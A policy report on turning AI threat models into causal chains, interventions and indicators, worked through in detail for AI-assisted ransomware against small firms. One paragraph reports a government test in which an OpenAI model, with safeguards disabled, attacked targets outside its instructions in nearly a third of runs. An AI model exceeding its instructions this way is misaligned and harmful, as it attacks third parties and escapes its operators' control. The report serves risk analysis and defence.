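# How AI policy links threat models to interventions and indicators

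## What linking a threat model to a policy involves

AI policy consists of the laws, rules, company practices and public programmes meant to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. Every such measure is based on a belief about how the harm happens. Linking a threat model to a policy means writing that belief out as a sequence of events, marking the event that the policy should prevent, and choosing measurements that would reveal a mistake.

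A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and under which conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses the term mostly for cases with an adversary who means to do damage, such as a cybercriminal, but notes that some writers include threats without one. AI policy needs the wider sense because some harms, such as a wave of job losses, can happen without anyone intending them. To make a threat model usable, an analyst lays it out as a *causal chain*, meaning the ordered steps from a source of risk (such as an AI capability) to a harm in the world. Each *step* is an event that must happen for that route to end in harm.

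For example, an insurer might fear that its customer records will be stolen in the coming year. In the scenario it fears most, a criminal group targets the insurer, an employee gives up a password in reply to a message the group wrote with a chatbot, and the group uses that employee's account to reach the records before anyone notices. An *intervention* is a law, rule, company practice or public programme meant to make a step in such a scenario less likely or to reduce the harm. Here, it could be a rule requiring chatbot developers to block requests for messages that trick people into giving up passwords.

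The rule assumes that the group has no other way to write equally convincing messages. This is a *load-bearing assumption*, a claim that would make an intervention useless or harmful if it were false. An *indicator* is a measurement that gives evidence about whether a step or an assumption holds. The insurer could run mock attacks on its own staff, some written by hand and some with a chatbot, and count how many obtain a password. A *trigger value* is the level of an indicator at which a stated action is due. The insurer might decide in advance to issue physical security keys once half of the mock attacks succeed.

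### Drawing the chain

Touzet and colleagues split the analyst's work into scenario building, their term for laying out the steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns those steps a likelihood and a severity. They want both, because analysts who only estimate risk miss some routes to harm, and they need the estimates to settle trade-offs. (Elsewhere in AI policy, a *scenario* usually means a single concrete, dated story of how events could unfold, and this report uses the word in that narrower sense from here on.) SaferAI, which nearly all the paper's authors belong to, has a six-step method for combining the two, with ransomware as a worked example.

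For the insurer, suppose the steps of the password route (route A) have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose also that the probability of a dishonest employee copying the records and selling them (route B) is 0.02.

An engineer who draws a *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. AND gates join events that must all happen, and OR gates join events any one of which is enough. In the insurer's tree, the theft is at the top, and an OR gate connects it to routes A and B. An AND gate joins the three steps of route A. The engineer calculates probabilities from the bottom of the tree up, multiplying at the AND gate to get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 for route A. At the OR gate, if the routes are independent, the engineer subtracts the chance that neither succeeds from one, which gives 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 0.059. The tree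 also shows the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that suffice for the harm. Route B is a cut set with a single member, because the employee's act is enough to cause the theft.

An *event tree* runs forwards from a first event. For the insurer, that event could be the arrival of a false message. The path splits on whether an employee answers it; if one does, on whether an alarm goes off; and if it does, on whether anybody reacts in time. Each branch gets a probability, and the outcomes range from no effect to a locked account to stolen records. Event trees therefore suit questions about safeguards and about partial failures, which a fault tree built around one harm leaves out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale application of both techniques in its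 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Other safety-critical industries later adopted them.

A *Bayesian network* handles steps whose probabilities depend on one another. The analyst draws each event or condition as a node, adds arrows to show which nodes influence others, and gives each node a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. Suppose the group that attacks the insurer is equally likely to be skilled or clumsy. A skilled group obtains a password with probability 0.7 and then reaches the records with probability 0.35; for a clumsy group the figures are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages for the two steps are still 0.4 and 0.2, so an analyst who estimated each step separately and multiplied the results would get 0.08. But the chance of passing both is (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.05) / 2 = 0.125, which raises the probability of Route A from 0.04 to about 0.063. The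 chance is higher because the groups that get past the first barrier are mostly skilled.

Networks also let an analyst revise the estimates as test results or incidents come in. But they require many probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from specialists among the technique's main weaknesses. For new AI risks, specialists are often the only source, so analysts use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with ranges, from them. In one common form, the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others'.

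Jackson and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can list the ways a system can fail before it does. A language model works in open-ended settings, its decision logic is opaque, and it can fail in ways that mask the error in its output. Any fault tree for such a system probably lacks some branches, and omitting a branch under an OR gate always makes the total too low.

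### How much a rule is worth

Suppose the government's rule on chatbots halves the probability that an employee gives up a password, from 0.4 to 0.2. Using the original figures, which don't separate skilled and clumsy groups for simplicity, the probability for Route A falls to 0.02 and the total falls by about a third, from 0.059 to 0.040. The total falls by less than half because the rule does nothing about the dishonest employee.

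Criminals may adapt, though. A group that gets nowhere with messages can start offering bribes, which raises route B.

| Situation | Route A | Route B | Total | Cut in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.059 | – |
| Rule, nobody switches | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 33% |
| Rule, some attackers switch | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.049 | 17% |
| Rule, more attackers switch | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.059 | 0% |

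The rule has the same effect on its target step in all three cases, but the reduction in risk ranges from a third to nothing, depending on what people do on a route the rule does not cover. Two analysts can therefore agree on every number in route A and still disagree about whether to pass the rule, if one expects blocked attackers to give up and the other expects them to turn to bribery. A claim like this is called a *crux*. Two threat models differ on it, and settling it would change the recommendation based on one of them. Evidence about bribery might settle this crux, but further studies of chatbots would not.

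The same figures illustrate two terms common in debates about AI misuse. *Baseline risk* is the risk that would exist without the AI system, and *uplift* is how much using AI increases a person's or group's ability to do something. If a group writing its messages by hand would obtain a password with probability 0.2, the uplift at that step is the increase from 0.2 to 0.4, and the baseline risk is 0.040. Doubling the group's ability at that one step raises the total risk by only about half, so a rule that removed the uplift completely would still leave the insurer with two thirds of the risk it started with.

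### Finding the assumptions

The insurer's fault tree would not have prompted anyone to ask about switching. Planners can look for such assumptions directly with a method from the end of the Cold War. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe how they developed it at RAND, a non-profit research institution, for the US Army. The Army's planners had been extrapolating from trends, which became a poor guide when the Soviet empire collapsed. The new method started instead with something knowable, the beliefs on which the existing plan depended.

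The method has five steps. Planners list the plan's important assumptions and identify those that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

An assumption counts as important if its negation would significantly change the plan. The Army expected to fight alongside other nations' forces and spent heavily on preparing to, but that assumption was not important in this sense, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone in a particular case. The unstated assumption that "our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" was important, because the whole concept depended on it. The team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit, and among the examples it published, only the implicit ones arguably qualified as important.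 Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing", which is now the more widely used term. According to the summary of RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), many unwelcome surprises go back to an assumption that leaders had not expected to fail or had forgotten they were making.

A *signpost* is an event or threshold that clearly shows a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. In the terms above, it is an indicator with a trigger value. Dewar and colleagues borrow an example from Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform for a North Atlantic gas field. The investment rested on the assumption that gas prices would hold, and prices depended partly on an informal European agreement that limited Soviet suppliers to 35 per cent of the market. Shell's planners worked out what a Soviet opening to the West would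 look like and listed people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

Good signposts are hard to find. They have to be unambiguous. The RAND team judged that a single United Nations intervention would not prove that the UN had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and neither would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. Signposts also have to be genuine, because opponents send false signals. This matters for AI rules too, because a company that knows which test result will bring burdensome duties has a reason to influence the test.

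*Shaping actions* keep an assumption true, or help make it fail if planners would welcome that. *Hedging actions* prepare for its failure. Dewar gives the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. The insurer's government could shape by persuading other countries to put the same duty on their chatbot developers, so that criminals can't switch to chatbots from countries without it. The insurer hedges by issuing physical keys, so that a stolen password alone no longer opens the account.

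How well the method works is an open question. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove the worth of a planning method, and they instead rely on whether planners find it useful. The method does at least produce a list of claims that someone should be checking.

### Choosing where to act

A government that has found the step it wants to block still has to decide whom to regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein wrote their primer, published by the Institute for Law & AI, largely to answer this. They divide the path from silicon to harm into seven stages:

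1. chip designers and manufacturers
2. cloud providers, which rent out computing power
3. data suppliers
4. model developers
5. application deployers, which build products on the models
6. complementary and enabling platforms
7. end users

The stages are roles, and one company can fill several. Google rents out computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and deploys them.

Policies that act higher up this list tend to be less precise. Chips are general-purpose, so an export control that keeps advanced chips from a weapons programme also keeps them from medical research and climate modelling. The same capacity can generate phishing emails or legitimate marketing copy, and whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that a chip maker never sees. Deployers and users know more about that context, and rules aimed at them can forbid one use and leave the rest alone. Curl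 and Rozenshtein add that such rules require somebody to monitor individual uses, and the firms best placed to do it may lack the money or the motive.

Reach, however, is a reason to target computing power. Courts can do little about an anonymous criminal or a foreign government, whereas a few companies dominate the chip industry. By the primer's figures, Nvidia holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading factories use. Computing power is also countable, and large training runs are hard to hide. Cloud providers can also cut a customer off at once.

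Controls on chips and on cloud computing both rest on the assumption that the amount of computing power a developer can get is a fair proxy for what its models can do. If better algorithms let a small cluster produce a dangerous model, the controls will not prevent it. The controls may also encourage developers to find such algorithms. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficiency of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may be an unintended result of limits on Chinese firms' access to chips. They also report a dispute over whether export controls have helped China's own chip industry by encouraging investment in it. This is another case of the switching problem, in which the pressure that makes an intervention effective also gives people a reason to find a way around it. One signpost would be the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of dangerous ability, measured every year.

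Partly for these reasons, the primer recommends measures that strengthen defenders over measures that keep capabilities from attackers, where there is a choice. For the insurer, this would favour the security keys over the rule on chatbots. The keys work no matter who writes the message, though they don't protect against a dishonest employee. The primer gives nuclear weapons as an example of a harm where no such choice exists.

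### Choosing what to measure

Some indicators change before harm occurs, and others only afterward. The success rate of mock attacks is an early indicator, available before any criminal has tried. The number of stolen records is a late one. It measures what the insurer cares about, but only after the loss, and if thefts are rare, a year without any proves little. An early indicator leaves time to act, but its usefulness depends on every step assumed between the measurement and the harm. This trade-off is harder when damage is irreversible, because a late indicator cannot trigger action in time to prevent a catastrophe. Policymakers can still learn from one after slow, repairable harm.

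Most published numbers about AI risk measure capability, such as the share of hacking exercises that a model solves. Touzet and colleagues insist that analysts should treat these scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output, which is expressed in terms of likelihood and harm. A score leaves out who the attackers are, whom they target and how they would reach that target. In the insurer's tree, a chatbot's skill at writing messages affects one of the four events.

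Policies nevertheless rely on these scores because they are available early. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured model ability at which a developer or a rule requires specified safeguards. It is reasonable when the remaining steps of the chain are well understood. Otherwise, it may trigger safeguards too soon, or only after the danger has arrived by another route.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, goes further and objects to chains that start from the model at all. It gives the example of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But nearly 1,400 people died because of a combination of the hurricane, the levee, weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, and a stronger levee fixes only one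 of those. The essay argues that AI governance follows the same pattern, with each company reducing the hazard in its own component and nobody checking whether the reductions add up to less harm. It recommends that policymakers start from the harm and map the people, organisations and technology that together produce it.

The objection is strong against threat models that cover only the AI system, but weaker against fault trees, which start from the harm and can include failures of public services as well as of models. An analysis also cannot start from experience when the harm has never happened. For loss of control over an advanced AI system, for example, analysts have to reason forwards from what models can do.

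All of this fits in a table with five columns: the step, the assumption the intervention depends on, the intervention, the indicator and its latest reading. The same columns work for cases as different as ransomware and job losses. The table below shows the insurer's case, with invented readings.

| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group picks the insurer | Arrests deter other groups | Police action against known groups | Attempted attacks per month | 40, steady for a year |
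| An employee gives up a password | The group has no other way to write convincing messages | Rule that chatbots must block such requests | Mock attacks that obtain a password, by chatbot and by hand | 4 in 10 by chatbot, 2 in 10 by hand |
| The group reaches the records unnoticed | The alarm covers every account that can open the records | Monitoring of unusual downloads | Time from mock intrusion to alarm | 3 hours |
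| An employee copies and sells the records | Blocked groups do not turn to bribery | Limits on who can open the records | Bribe offers that staff report | No data |

The insurer has good data on the password step, which the argument about chatbots is about, but no data on bribery, which the value of the rule depends on.

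## Ransomware: a causal chain with a number on every step

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, which is called *double extortion*. Operators write the software and run the websites where stolen data appears, while affiliates use the software to break into companies and pay the operators about a fifth of each ransom.

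*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was the first large trial of SaferAI's six-step method for quantifying risk. It applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and gives the full working for one of them, ransomware against small and medium firms. Each number comes with its reasoning, so a reader who doubts the total can look for the step they think is wrong.

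### Choosing the scenario and building the chain

The first step is to decide what to model. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept combinations that were common and realistic and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They ended up with nine:

- invoice fraud by amateurs
- data theft with purchased passwords
- theft of login details for resale
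- attacks that overload a company's online services
- ransomware against small firms
- ransomware against large firms
- sabotage of a regional electricity utility
- sabotage of a large, multi-state utility
- espionage by a leading state against an arms manufacturer

They left out attacks where they expected AI to add little, so the nine are not a representative sample of cybercrime. Even if AI raises the risk in most of them, it may not raise the risk from most attacks.

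In the small-firm scenario, the attacker is an affiliate group of about ten experienced people with about $1 million in resources. It looks for companies with 75 to 250 employees, $10 million to $50 million in revenue, and basic security. The group gets in through a known flaw in internet-facing software and uses double extortion.

The second step is to break the scenario into factors. The formula has four:

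expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability of success is itself a chain. Murray and colleagues took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, and included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They left out *persistence*, which means keeping access after a machine restarts, because a fast group can do without it. They gave scouting and the gathering of tools a probability of 100 per cent, since a target can do almost nothing to stop either. (Better scouting still counts, but it has to show up as a higher probability at a later step.)

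The product rule then gives the chance of completing the whole attack:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Here s₁ is success at the first step, and the bar means "given". To keep the questions manageable, the team asked experts only for the probability of each step given success at the one before. This simplification is exact if a group can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones, because success at one step then implies success at all the steps before it. Real intruders repeat steps and change their order, so the simplification is an approximation. It also treats every step as either a success or a failure, although a clumsy entry that sets off an alarm may let the attack continue with worse odds.

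| Step | Most likely probability without AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Reaching other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
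| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

The nine probabilities multiply to 6.4 per cent. No step is very hard, yet about 15 attempts in 16 fail.

### Estimating the baseline

The third step is to estimate the baseline risk. To estimate the number of actors, the team started with about 700 affiliates worldwide, assuming that three large ransomware operations had 150 each and five smaller ones had 50 each. They judged that about 200 were groups of the right size. They assumed that 40 per cent of those groups target firms in the chosen range, that 40 per cent of those that do use double extortion, and that 29 per cent of those using double extortion get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

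The estimate of how many attacks a ten-person group attempts each year draws on three calculations. The group has enough working time for about 150 attempts. Past records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year, which would require about 350 attempts. A group that wants one paid ransom a month would need about 400. The final estimate is 200, weighted most heavily toward the working-time figure.

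The last two calculations both assume that one attempt in ten succeeds. With the team's later estimate of 6.4 per cent, they would give roughly 550 and 625 attempts. At that rate, 200 attempts would yield about 13 successful attacks a year, while past records suggest about 35 for a group of ten. The baseline, which excludes any effect of AI, may therefore be too low by a factor of nearly three.

The team put the average ransom at $550,000 and assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay, for an expected $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery, including lost business, costs the victim about $650,000 whether or not it pays the ransom. Expected damage is therefore about $0.8 million per successful attack, and the total is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

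Murray and colleagues checked this against outside figures. If every affiliate in the world earned as much on average as those in their ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement supports the ransom estimate, but it doesn't test the recovery costs that make up most of the damage.

The formula shows how changing one factor affects the result. The first row below is the published baseline, and the changes in the other rows are invented.

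| Change | Actors | Attempts | Probability of success | Damage per success | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $0.80m | $102m |
| Two more groups join | 12 | 200 | 6.4% | $0.80m | $123m |
| AI raises "running malicious code" from 50% to 60% | 10 | 200 | 7.7% | $0.80m | $123m |
| AI raises all four factors by a fifth | 12 | 240 | 7.7% | $0.96m | $212m |
| Same, but patching cuts "getting in" from 60% to 30% | 12 | 240 | 3.8% | $0.96m | $106m |

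A modest rise in every factor doubles the damage, so tests of one ability at a time can easily miss a large increase in risk. Some steps also have more room to rise than others, since a probability of 90 per cent can rise by only a ninth, whereas one of 50 per cent can double. Defenders have no such limit. They can halve the damage by halving any one of the nine probabilities, so they can choose the one that is cheapest to reduce.

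### From test scores to uplift

The fourth step is to pick indicators that show when AI has changed the factors. Murray and colleagues searched two dozen *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models, for realistic tasks that they could rank by difficulty and that current models could not yet all solve. They chose Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. In BountyBench, an AI agent has to detect, exploit or repair real flaws for which companies have paid rewards.

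A score doesn't show which tasks an AI model solved, and AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench's detection tasks in 2025 solved five of the 47, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To turn this result into a single level, the team added those ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed at or below 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder tasks.

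Some factors are also only loosely related to the benchmarks they are matched with. Finding flaws in real software closely resembles the "getting in" step, but neither benchmark tests the persuasion used in ransom negotiations. The team matched negotiation success with Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a group encrypts data, and concedes that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

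The fifth step is to estimate the uplift. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study of the small-firm scenario. Each expert considered ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop and estimated again. Each round required 50 sets of answers from each expert, even after the team dropped the steps already at 85 per cent or more.

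Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the rest, Murray and colleagues gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists with different backgrounds and had it answer as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The sixth step combines the estimates by simulation. Multiplying the best guesses is not enough because most of these quantities are lopsided. If the number of groups could be anything from one to 40 and was most likely ten, one common formula for the average gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme, so the average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. That is about a third higher than the best guess, and such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. The team therefore fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and ran many thousands of simulations, each of which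 drew one value for every factor and multiplied them. Each simulation used a single expert's estimates, so that someone who was pessimistic about one factor stayed pessimistic about the others.

### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI. It rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts cited personalised emails and faster research on victims. No single factor drove the increases. AI seemed to help most with getting in, running code and the final damaging act, though this varied widely between scenarios. The results did not show that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones.

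All of that comes from simulated experts. On the one scenario that human experts also rated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and always within 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower than the human estimates. These gaps compound because total risk is the product of four factors, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the published uplift for the other eight scenarios is too small.

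Some of the apparent fall in risk in the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large firms, comes from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty. They did argue that current AI tools might mislead or slow down a skilled team, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the long upper tail of a lopsided estimate lowers its average, even if nobody believes AI has made attackers less capable.

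The ranges are very wide even within one scenario. For small-firm ransomware with the AI available in late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million a year, and the middle 90 per cent of results ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which steps AI affects most. They also think publishing figures lets experts see precisely where they disagree.

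That second claim is easier to defend. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), points out that later loss figures can contradict a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage, but not a forecast of a "significant" rise. It is harder to say how to validate expert estimates when no loss figures exist, or what happens when steps that analysts treat as independent are not. The paper does not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

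### Where each intervention acts

Patching lowers the probability of the "getting in" step. British police and security agencies say that criminals usually have a working attack within a week of a patch's release, while about a tenth of devices still lack the patch after four months. Halving this step's probability would halve the scenario's damage, to $51 million. But the scenario only covers groups that get in through software flaws. The security firm Sophos found that among companies with 100 to 250 employees, such flaws were the root cause of 29 per cent of ransomware incidents, and stolen login details were the root cause of 30 per cent. A group that runs out of unpatched targets can buy a password instead, and this risk model would not count its attacks. The case for patching assumes that having to switch would deter some groups.

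Defenders' tools act in the middle of the chain. Monitoring software can stop malicious code or detect an intruder moving between machines, and a second login factor makes stolen administrator passwords less useful. Only about a third of medium-sized companies use a second factor, compared with 87 per cent of large ones. Monitoring also works only if somebody reads the alert in time. The security firm Secureworks reported that the average time between an intruder entering a network and launching the attack fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. A small firm without night staff may therefore lose its files even if it has monitoring software.

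Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses to AI-assisted attacks because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster. Their uplift figures therefore describe what happens when criminals gain AI and their victims' defenses stay the same. If AI also helps small firms patch software and sort security alerts, the net increase would be smaller.

Backups reduce both the chance that encryption does serious harm and the cost of recovery. They are an attractive target for policy because recovery costs make up most of the damage and because backups work however the group got in. They don't help against the threat to publish stolen data, and the team cites a figure that 58 per cent of backups fail during recovery.

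Police action can reduce the number of actors. The scenario has only ten groups, so removing one would cut expected damage by a tenth, provided its members don't join another group. But in 2024, when police disrupted LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware operations, the number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 to 95.

Restricting access to the strongest AI models reduces only the uplift, the damage AI adds to the baseline. The risk model assumes that every attacker has full use of the best AI, either by getting round a company's safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability of getting access. This factor should apply only to the extra damage. Suppose baseline damage is $102 million, and AI would double it to $204 million if every group had access. If restrictions keep AI from three in four groups,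 damage comes to $102 million plus a quarter of the extra $102 million, or about $128 million. The restrictions work only while no equally capable model is available elsewhere.

### Two other ways to model the same threat

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian network that analysts keep updating, and use phishing, the sending of deceptive messages, as their case. They argue that many of AI companies' capability thresholds for cyber risk depend on words like "meaningful" and "significant", treat risk as yes-or-no, and compare a new AI model with earlier ones rather than with a world without AI. When each model is compared only with earlier ones, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

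To build the network, analysts break a threshold down into variables they can measure. One node might be the quality of the malicious content an AI model produces, with a few states up to "expert-level", and another might be how far an attack can scale. The final node gives probabilities for risk levels, from "low" to "intolerable". For phishing, the variables cover realistic writing, the choice and study of victims, automation, volume, and the use of AI to catch fraudulent messages. The last of these covers defenders, whom SaferAI left out.

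The two networks differ mainly in how they use new evidence. SaferAI's runs in one direction, from a benchmark score to an estimate of damage, and can't be used to calculate, for example, how likely one step is given that another succeeded. Jackson and colleagues want new evidence to update estimates throughout the network. They suggest treating an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations, so that it counts for less as data accumulates. If experts think that 30 per cent of AI-written messages get past filters, and the analyst gives this the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 6 messages in 20 getting through. If a field test then finds that 40 of 80 messages get through, the combined estimate is 46 in 100.

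This is a better design for monitoring, but someone has to supply the data and regularly review both the structure and the numbers. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on AI-enabled attacks is often unavailable, and that industry reports may overstate threats because the companies that publish them sell protection. SaferAI's baseline relies heavily on such reports.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, examine the resources an attack takes. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, they drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks to select typical ones, and asked experts to identify *bottlenecks*, steps that each take at least a tenth of the attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps take. For instance, if an attack takes 100 hours of work and AI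 halves a 40-hour step, the attacker saves 20 hours and can launch a quarter more attacks with the same staff. If AI instead eliminates a five-hour step, the attacker can launch about 5 per cent more.

The step that takes the most work may not be the one most likely to fail. In SaferAI's chain, scouting always succeeds, but it may take a lot of time. Which kind of step policy should target depends on whether labour limits the number of attacks. If it does, saving criminals time leads to more attacks, and policy should target whatever saves them the most. But SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that the AI of late 2025 would raise a group's most likely number of attempts only from 200 to 215 a year, because the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would still hold groups back.

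One case suggests that the estimated rise in attempts of 7 or 8 per cent is too low. Jackson and colleagues recount how, in 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. SaferAI's baseline group of ten skilled people manages about 13 successful attacks in a year. The 2025 case is only one example, it became known because it was striking, and the criminal stole data without encrypting it, which is easier. Still, such a small rise is hard to reconcile with one person working faster than the modelled team of ten.

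### The indicators in 2026

The benchmark scores in SaferAI's risk model date from October 2025. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55 and 60 per cent that autumn. At that pace, AI models would have solved every task by the middle of 2026. The best recorded score on BountyBench was 12.5 per cent, but its public rankings did not include the newest models, so the best achievable score was probably already higher.

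A benchmark is *saturated* when AI models solve nearly everything in it, and the risk model's damage estimate then stops rising as AI models improve. SaferAI's experts gave estimates for five tasks per benchmark, the last of which is close to the hardest in the benchmark. Any AI model that solves that task gets the top estimate, however much more capable it is. For small-firm ransomware, the simulated experts' most likely figure at that level is $196 million a year. After saturation, the top estimate is only a lower bound on expected damage. If an agency had set a dollar trigger above it, the risk model's estimate would never reach that trigger, however much damage criminals were doing.

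The flattening can also be partial. The factors tied to Cybench, including movement between machines and the cost of recovery, would stop rising while those tied to BountyBench kept rising. The estimate would then understate the growth in risk, with no visible sign of error. Fixing this requires choosing harder tasks and asking the experts again, which takes weeks or months.

AI capabilities may change sooner than that. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents complete reliably doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it grows about sevenfold in a year. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more damage, but a year after experts draw up a mapping, the technology is rather different from the one they assessed.

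Broader tests avoid some of these problems by running an attack from start to finish in a simulated network, which measures several steps together. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release and with the cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an attack through software that other systems depend on, against targets outside its instructions, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the test is better evidence about AI agents that exceed their instructions than about ransomware groups, as are the real intrusions by AI agents in 2026. But it does show an AI model completing a chain of steps that a benchmark of separate exercises would score one at a time.

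OpenAI's rating is the only indicator here tied to a stated action. The company's framework has two levels for cyber risk. An AI model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution. *Path to Astra*, published in September, named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

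For small-firm ransomware, the High rating is more relevant than the Critical one. The groups in SaferAI's scenario use publicly known flaws against companies with ordinary defences, so they have little need for an AI model that finds unknown flaws in hardened systems. Automating routine work would help them, and that capability, which the High level describes, was available seven months earlier. The Critical rating bears more directly on the sabotage and espionage scenarios. A government that waited for it before protecting small firms would be acting late.

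| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group sets out to attack small firms | Members of disrupted groups do not regroup | Police action against ransomware operations | Active ransomware groups | 95 in 2024, up from 68 in 2023 |
| The group gets in | Groups do not switch to stolen passwords | Faster patching | Root cause of incidents at firms with 100–250 employees | Software flaws 29%, stolen logins 30% (2025) |
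| The group gains administrator rights and spreads | Someone acts on alerts in time | Monitoring tools and a second login factor | Medium-sized companies with a second factor | 34% (2025) |
| The group encrypts files and blocks recovery | Backups are out of the intruder's reach and can be restored | Offline, tested backups | Backups that fail during recovery | 58% |
| AI raises the number of attacks and their success | Criminals cannot get equal capability elsewhere | Restricted access to the strongest AI models | BountyBench score; OpenAI's cyber rating | 12.5% (2025); Critical (September 2026) |

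## Biological weapons: which barrier each intervention relies on

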